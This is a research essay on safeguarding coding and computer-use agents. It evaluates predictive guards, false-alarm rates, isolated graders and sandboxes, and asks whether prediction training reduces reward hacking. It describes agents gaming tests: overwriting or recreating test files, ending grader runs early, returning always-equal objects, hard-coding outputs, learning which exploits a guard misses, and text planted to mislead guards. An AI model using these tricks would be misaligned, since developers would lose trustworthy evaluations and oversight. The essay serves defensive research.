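The longer forecasts were harder partly because the test required a model to guess what the agent would do in between before it could predict whether the sixth action would be risky. A deployed guard can check again at every step, so a poor long-range forecast may do little harm if the dangerous command comes later. A poor forecast matters more when an early action can't be undone or when the damage builds up gradually.

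The Qwen Team trained Qwen-AgentWorld to simulate environments. Its recall on the digital tasks stayed comparatively steady when it judged later actions directly. This suggests that prediction training might produce better guards, but that training isn't the only difference between Qwen-AgentWorld and the other models.

Someone can also mislead a guard, for instance with text in a web page or file that makes a dangerous action seem harmless.

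### Corrupted forecasts

A guard's benefits might come from the content of its forecasts or simply from stopping the agent. Zhao and colleagues tried to find out which by corrupting the forecasts in the blocking condition. They altered the explanation in one of four ways: deleting it, damaging its key words, replacing it with unrelated text, or replacing it with filler. In a fifth version, they reversed the forecast, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. They also replaced the forecast with real evidence from running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The table gives some results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks.

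| Information given to the guard and agent | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety was higher with an irrelevant explanation than with a real one, and highest when the forecast was backwards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains don't have to come from the agent using the forecast properly.

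That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't mean that accurate forecasts are unnecessary, because the decision to block an action still depended on one. The four versions with a missing or useless explanation kept the original judgement about whether an action was risky, so the guard could still block dangerous actions. These versions show that much of the safety came from the block. Task completion fell because the agent no longer learned why an action was blocked and had no useful advice for its next attempt.

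Only the reversed forecast changed that decision, but the agent then completed almost none of its tasks. Under the same condition, Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

The trial runs are a more demanding test because they remove forecasting errors about the immediate result. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4 with trial runs, and its completion score rose slightly. For Qwen and GLM, safety was about the same as with normal forecasts. A correct report on one action doesn't guarantee a safe session, because the agent may do something harmful later or the safety checks may not cover the problem.

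A guard can also approve a dangerous action that it blocked earlier. In a household simulation, an agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard scored the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and approved the action although the strip was still on. A code agent might get a destructive command approved in the same way if it tried the recommended precaution, failed and proposed the command again.

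### False alarms when harm is rare

Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so even a fairly accurate guard can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 10 of every 1,000 commands are harmful, a guard that catches 80% of them and flags 3% of harmless commands would correctly flag 8 commands and wrongly flag about 30.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 8 | 2 | 10 |
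| Harmless commands | about 30 | about 960 | 990 |

About 38 commands set off an alarm, and only eight of them are harmful. The chance that a flagged command is harmful is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.03 \times 0.99} \approx 0.21.$$

If only one command in 1,000 were harmful, the chance would fall to under 3%. Accuracy is a poor measure of a guard because, in the table's example, a guard that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 99% of commands, while the guard shown is correct on about 97% but prevents most of the harm.

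False alarms also add up during a long task. If an agent runs 50 harmless commands and each has an independent 3% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 78%. This is acceptable if the agent only has to rewrite a command, but it is a bigger problem if a person has to approve each flagged command, because people who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything.

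Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful commands through. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed command could do. A developer might accept many false alarms to catch a command that deletes a live database, but very few to catch one that deletes temporary files in a disposable container.

### Permissions, isolated graders and backups

A developer can often make an action impossible or harmless without predicting its consequences. To prevent edits to the tests, for example, the developer can keep them outside the agent's container and give the container read-only access to them. This is safer than only marking the test files read-only. On Linux, an agent that can write to the folder containing the tests can delete a read-only file and create a new one with the same name. An agent with administrator rights can also ignore ordinary file permissions.

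If an agent needs to change tests as part of its work, the developer can let it edit a copy of them and use the originals for grading. An isolated grader goes further by copying only the permitted program files into a fresh container with clean tests, settings and libraries after the agent has finished.

Isolation has to cover the running program as well as the files. If the grader loads the agent's code into the same process as the tests, that code can end the run early or return an object that counts as equal to anything, as Hu and colleagues' models learned to do. The grader can avoid this by running the submission in a separate process, collecting its output as plain data and comparing it outside that process. It should also treat a run that ends before all the checks are complete as a failure. These measures don't prevent hard-coding if the agent can guess the test inputs, and they don't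 catch faults that the tests miss.

For destructive commands, the equivalent precautions are sandboxes and backups. In a container with no access to outside files, the faulty clean-up command would destroy only the container. A backup would let the developer restore the project, provided the agent couldn't delete the backup too. Neither precaution can recall a sent email or make a published key secret again. Sandboxes can also fail, as they did when supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face.

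| Protection | Edit to a test file | Clean-up with an empty variable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive guard | Blocks it if the forecast and rule are right | Blocks it if the guard detects that the variable is empty | Wrong forecasts, false alarms, extra cost |
| Read-only tests | Prevents it | Protects only the tests | Exploits inside the program or settings |
| Isolated grader | Keeps it from affecting the reward | No protection for the agent's own files | Weak tests and hard-coding |
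| Backup | Restores the file but doesn't correct the reward | Restores the files | Recent work and outside effects |
| Sandbox | No protection inside the sandbox | Limits the damage to the sandbox | Damage to anything the agent may access |

These measures should come first where available, because they don't depend on a model recognising the danger. A guard is more useful for actions that a developer can't forbid. For example, an agent that maintains a live database needs permission to change it, and file permissions can't allow the necessary changes while blocking the disastrous ones. A trial run on a copy of the database would often be more reliable than a written forecast, but some systems are too large to copy, and a copy may not include the outside services that depend on the database.

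### What is missing for test tampering

SafePred's evaluation comes closest to covering test tampering. Chen and colleagues list hard-coded unit-test outputs among the long-term risks in OS-Harm, and some of the benchmark's tasks ask the agent to repair small programs. But they don't report how often the agent hard-coded an answer. On the 32 tasks set in a code editor, the agent followed the rules on 29 without SafePred and on all 32 with it, and completed seven in both cases. These tasks mix several risks, so the three violations without SafePred could have involved other problems, such as planted instructions or unsafe code.

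The other evaluations are less directly relevant. HarnessAudit covers tools, files and private information, and OSGuard's six hazard types include overwriting files and changing the wrong target. A guard that prevents those mistakes might also detect an edit to an expected answer. But while an agent that overwrites a file by accident has no reason to resist correction, one that has been rewarded for passing by changing tests may try a less obvious method if the guard blocks it.

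Using a guard during reinforcement learning could make this worse. If the guard blocks direct edits to the tests but wrongly approves a change to the settings, the policy could learn which exploits the guard fails to predict, much as SWE-World's agent learned which invalid repairs its virtual test runner accepted. An isolated grader would remove the reward for both exploits, whatever the guard predicted.

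Researchers could directly test whether prediction helps by running the same agent on existing exploitation benchmarks with no guard, a reactive guard and a predictive guard. Both guards would use the same rules and the same language model. The researchers would count the exploits that each guard stopped, the exploits that succeeded after a revision, and the tasks that the agent completed honestly. Some tasks should require legitimate changes to tests. Otherwise, a guard that blocked every edit to a test file would get a perfect score for preventing tampering with those files, even though making them read-only would do the same with almost no overhead.

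## Should prediction training be promoted as a remedy for reward hacking?

Developers designed prediction training to make agents better at programming, unlike guards, isolated graders and backups, which they build to prevent harm. Someone might still recommend prediction training as a safety measure, arguing that an agent that foresees the results of its actions will behave better. That recommendation could affect which research gets funding and how carefully developers protect their graders.

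### Safety gains and ability gains

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn researchers who want to reduce extreme risks from AI that a method can improve a safety measure and also make a model more capable. They call the added capability a capabilities externality. It isn't necessarily bad, but it can help or harm safety, so the method's overall effect is harder to judge.

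An exploitation rate can mislead in this way, because it may fall only because the agent gets stuck less often.

To detect such cases, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both the safety goal and general ability. Researchers have measured large gains in task success from prediction training, but not its effect on reward hacking. In their questionnaire for safety papers, Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask whether the work advances general abilities such as prediction, self-supervised learning and sequential decision-making. Prediction training plausibly advances all three, though Hendrycks and Mazeika don't treat any single answer as decisive.

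One suggestion is that especially cautious researchers avoid any safety work that also makes AI systems more capable. Followed strictly, this would rule out a method that nearly eliminated reward hacking but made the agent slightly better at programming. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the safety benefit outweighs the risk from the added ability. Nobody can yet make that comparison for prediction training.

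### Does the measure only track ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title for the practice of presenting work as safety research when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves other properties. To find out which safety benchmarks make this easy, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability. They standardized the scores and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. Model $i$'s capabilities score is

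$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij},$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the model's standardized score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is that test's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and −100% means that it is reversed.

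Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. The table gives four examples, with higher scores meaning safer models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
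| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but tended to behave worse in the games and flatter users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may track ability more closely than tests of propensity do, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it. A test that asked agents to recognize test tampering or predict its effects might track ability as ETHICS does. Prediction training could then raise an agent's score without making it tamper less.

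The method compares many models on one benchmark, so it can't directly classify a training technique, but it can help researchers choose a measure of exploitation. The gap between visible and hidden test scores in *SpecBench* is a poor choice because it tends to shrink as ability rises. In the text games with planted opportunities to cheat, the correlation between cheating and honest wins was about 0.33. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low, but 12 models are too few to be confident in this estimate.

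Later researchers often stop following conventions such as comparing methods on the same model, so Ren and colleagues prefer measures that are designed to control for ability. Tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating nearly do this, if researchers count attempted exploits as well as successful ones.

A correlation between rankings also shows only whether more capable models score better, not how much a given gain in capability would lower the exploitation rate. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the work on a forum, where the commenter nostalgebraist asked what the paper meant by a benchmark's "slope", which its methods section doesn't explain. If slope means how much a score changes as capability rises, it matters here too.

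### The case against promotion

Promoting prediction training could speed up the development of more capable agents. ECHO can raise final scores and make training more efficient. With ECHO, Qwen3-8B took 240 steps to match the best combined score that GRPO alone reached in 460. ECHO also raised Qwen3-14B's final scores, but did not speed up its training. The blog post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against advancing selected abilities for the sake of safety, because the problems that hold back safety research also hold back AI development in general. This overlap between safety research and general development is especially large for terminal prediction, which could help an agent with almost any task it does in a terminal.

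Labelling prediction training as a safety method could also create false assurance. A developer who believes that an agent avoids exploits because it foresees their consequences might leave the test files writable or review fewer passing solutions. If the training had made the agent's exploits more effective, the developer would have weakened the defences when they mattered more. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that safety work in general can create a false sense of security, but they see this as a reason for vigilance rather than an argument against safety work. The concern is greater for prediction training because it has no measured benefit to offset the risk.

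Promoting prediction training might also draw effort away from methods that target exploitation directly. ECHO requires little extra computation, but researchers' time and grant money are limited. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers applying for grants, and companies in their public relations, have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety research. Shrivastava and colleagues present ECHO as a way to improve performance, not as safety research.

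### If developers will use it anyway

Promoting prediction training may do little harm if developers would adopt it anyway. Microsoft Research, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen Team have already trained models to predict how programs or environments behave, to improve the models' performance. This shows that developers don't need a safety argument to be interested in the technique, though it doesn't show how widely others will adopt it.

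The safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He expected that developers would eventually have used it anyway, and that incidental gains from safety research would make up only a small part of AI progress. The blog post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes this argument and objects that developers often overlook ideas that seem obvious in hindsight, that small early advances can compound, and that the total effect could be large if every safety researcher reasoned this way.

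Commenters on the post disputed the point about compounding. If progress is exponential, a one-time gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount. For example, if capabilities double every year, a 1% gain brings later milestones forward by $\log_2(1.01)$ years, or about five days, whether the gain comes now or in five years. Compounding could matter more if AI progress speeds up further progress, but the post doesn't show how large that effect would be.

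One commenter also pointed out that Christiano's argument is only about the size of the harm and gives no reason to advance capabilities. It therefore offers only limited support for promoting prediction training. If developers will use the technique anyway, they will get any safety benefit without promotion. Promotion would then mostly change what people believe about the technique, so false assurance would be a more serious objection than faster progress.

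### Accidents and open models

A better argument for promoting prediction training is that it might prevent accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a better world model makes an agent more capable but can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences. An agent has a reason to stop if it foresees that its clean-up command will delete every file, but not if it foresees that tampering will make the tests pass. So even good evidence that prediction training reduces accidents wouldn't show that it reduces reward hacking.

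Outside groups could test both possibilities by running the missing comparison without a large developer's cooperation, because much of the work uses open models. Meta released CWM's weights, and the ECHO experiments started from open Qwen3 models. The availability of these models is a good reason to fund the experiment, which doesn't require promoting prediction training as a remedy first.

### What evidence for a remedy looks like

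Wu and Tang tested a method that directly targets exploitation and also measured its effect on coding ability, which makes their work a useful comparison. The method uses representation engineering, which finds patterns that correspond to particular concepts in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of them about programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes someone closing support tickets without fixing the problems, and the second describes someone fixing them. The average difference between the activations for the two sentences, across 60 of the pairs, gave a "shortcut direction" that correctly separated the sentences in the other 20. During training, attempts that rewrote the tests scored higher along this direction than attempts that left the tests alone in about 97% of pairwise comparisons.

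Their method, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of attempts with above-average shortcut scores before GRPO compares the group. In its more effective version, an attempt whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average has its reward $r$ changed to

$$r' = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Attempts with average or lower scores keep their full reward. A successful rewrite of the tests normally earns 3.5. If its shortcut score is one standard deviation above average, it earns 0.94 with $\alpha = 1$, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles. With $\alpha = 2$, it earns −1.62. This may explain why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2.

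The table gives the results in percent. Wu and Tang measured cheating on LeetCode problems where the models could overwrite the tests, and coding ability on problems where they couldn't, so cheating could not inflate the coding scores.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | LeetCode | HumanEval | Llama-3.2: cheating | LeetCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no remedy | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 |
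| Shortcut direction suppressed during writing | 72.3 | 6.1 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 3.0 | 44.5 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 61.2 | 23.6 | 4.3 | 45.1 |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 47.6 |
| Loophole closed, no remedy | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 |

Advantage Modification reduced cheating and restored much of the coding ability that the models had lost or failed to gain while learning to cheat. It also reduced cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. It doesn't seem to be a general way to make models better at programming. When Wu and Tang closed the loophole, Phi-4-mini scored 15.0% on LeetCode with the method and 15.2% without it, while Llama-3.2 scored 6.8% either way. Llama-3.2 gained 6.6 points on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, but Wu and Tang attribute such differences to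 sampling variation.

These results support a safety claim because they show a large drop in exploitation with little sign of a capabilities externality. But they cover only small models and one kind of exploit, and the tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs. It is also unclear how the shortcut score would distinguish between attempts at the same problem, because the paper describes taking it from the end of the prompt, which all those attempts share.

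Closing the loophole worked better than any of the remedies, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting an agent's permissions is generally simpler. Advantage Modification would be most useful for loopholes that developers don't know about or can't close, but Wu and Tang haven't tested it on those.

### What to claim and what to report

Developers and funders don't have enough evidence to call prediction training a remedy for reward hacking or to protect graders less because of it. A developer could reasonably claim today that prediction training has improved small open models on terminal tasks and that its effect on reward hacking is unknown. A funder could describe a grant as paying for a test of that effect.

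Anyone who makes a stronger claim should report exploitation and honest success with and without prediction training, and results for mismatched output. They should also report how strongly their measure of exploitation correlates with general ability across a range of models. Finally, they should report what simpler protections, such as denying write access to the tests, achieve on the same tasks.
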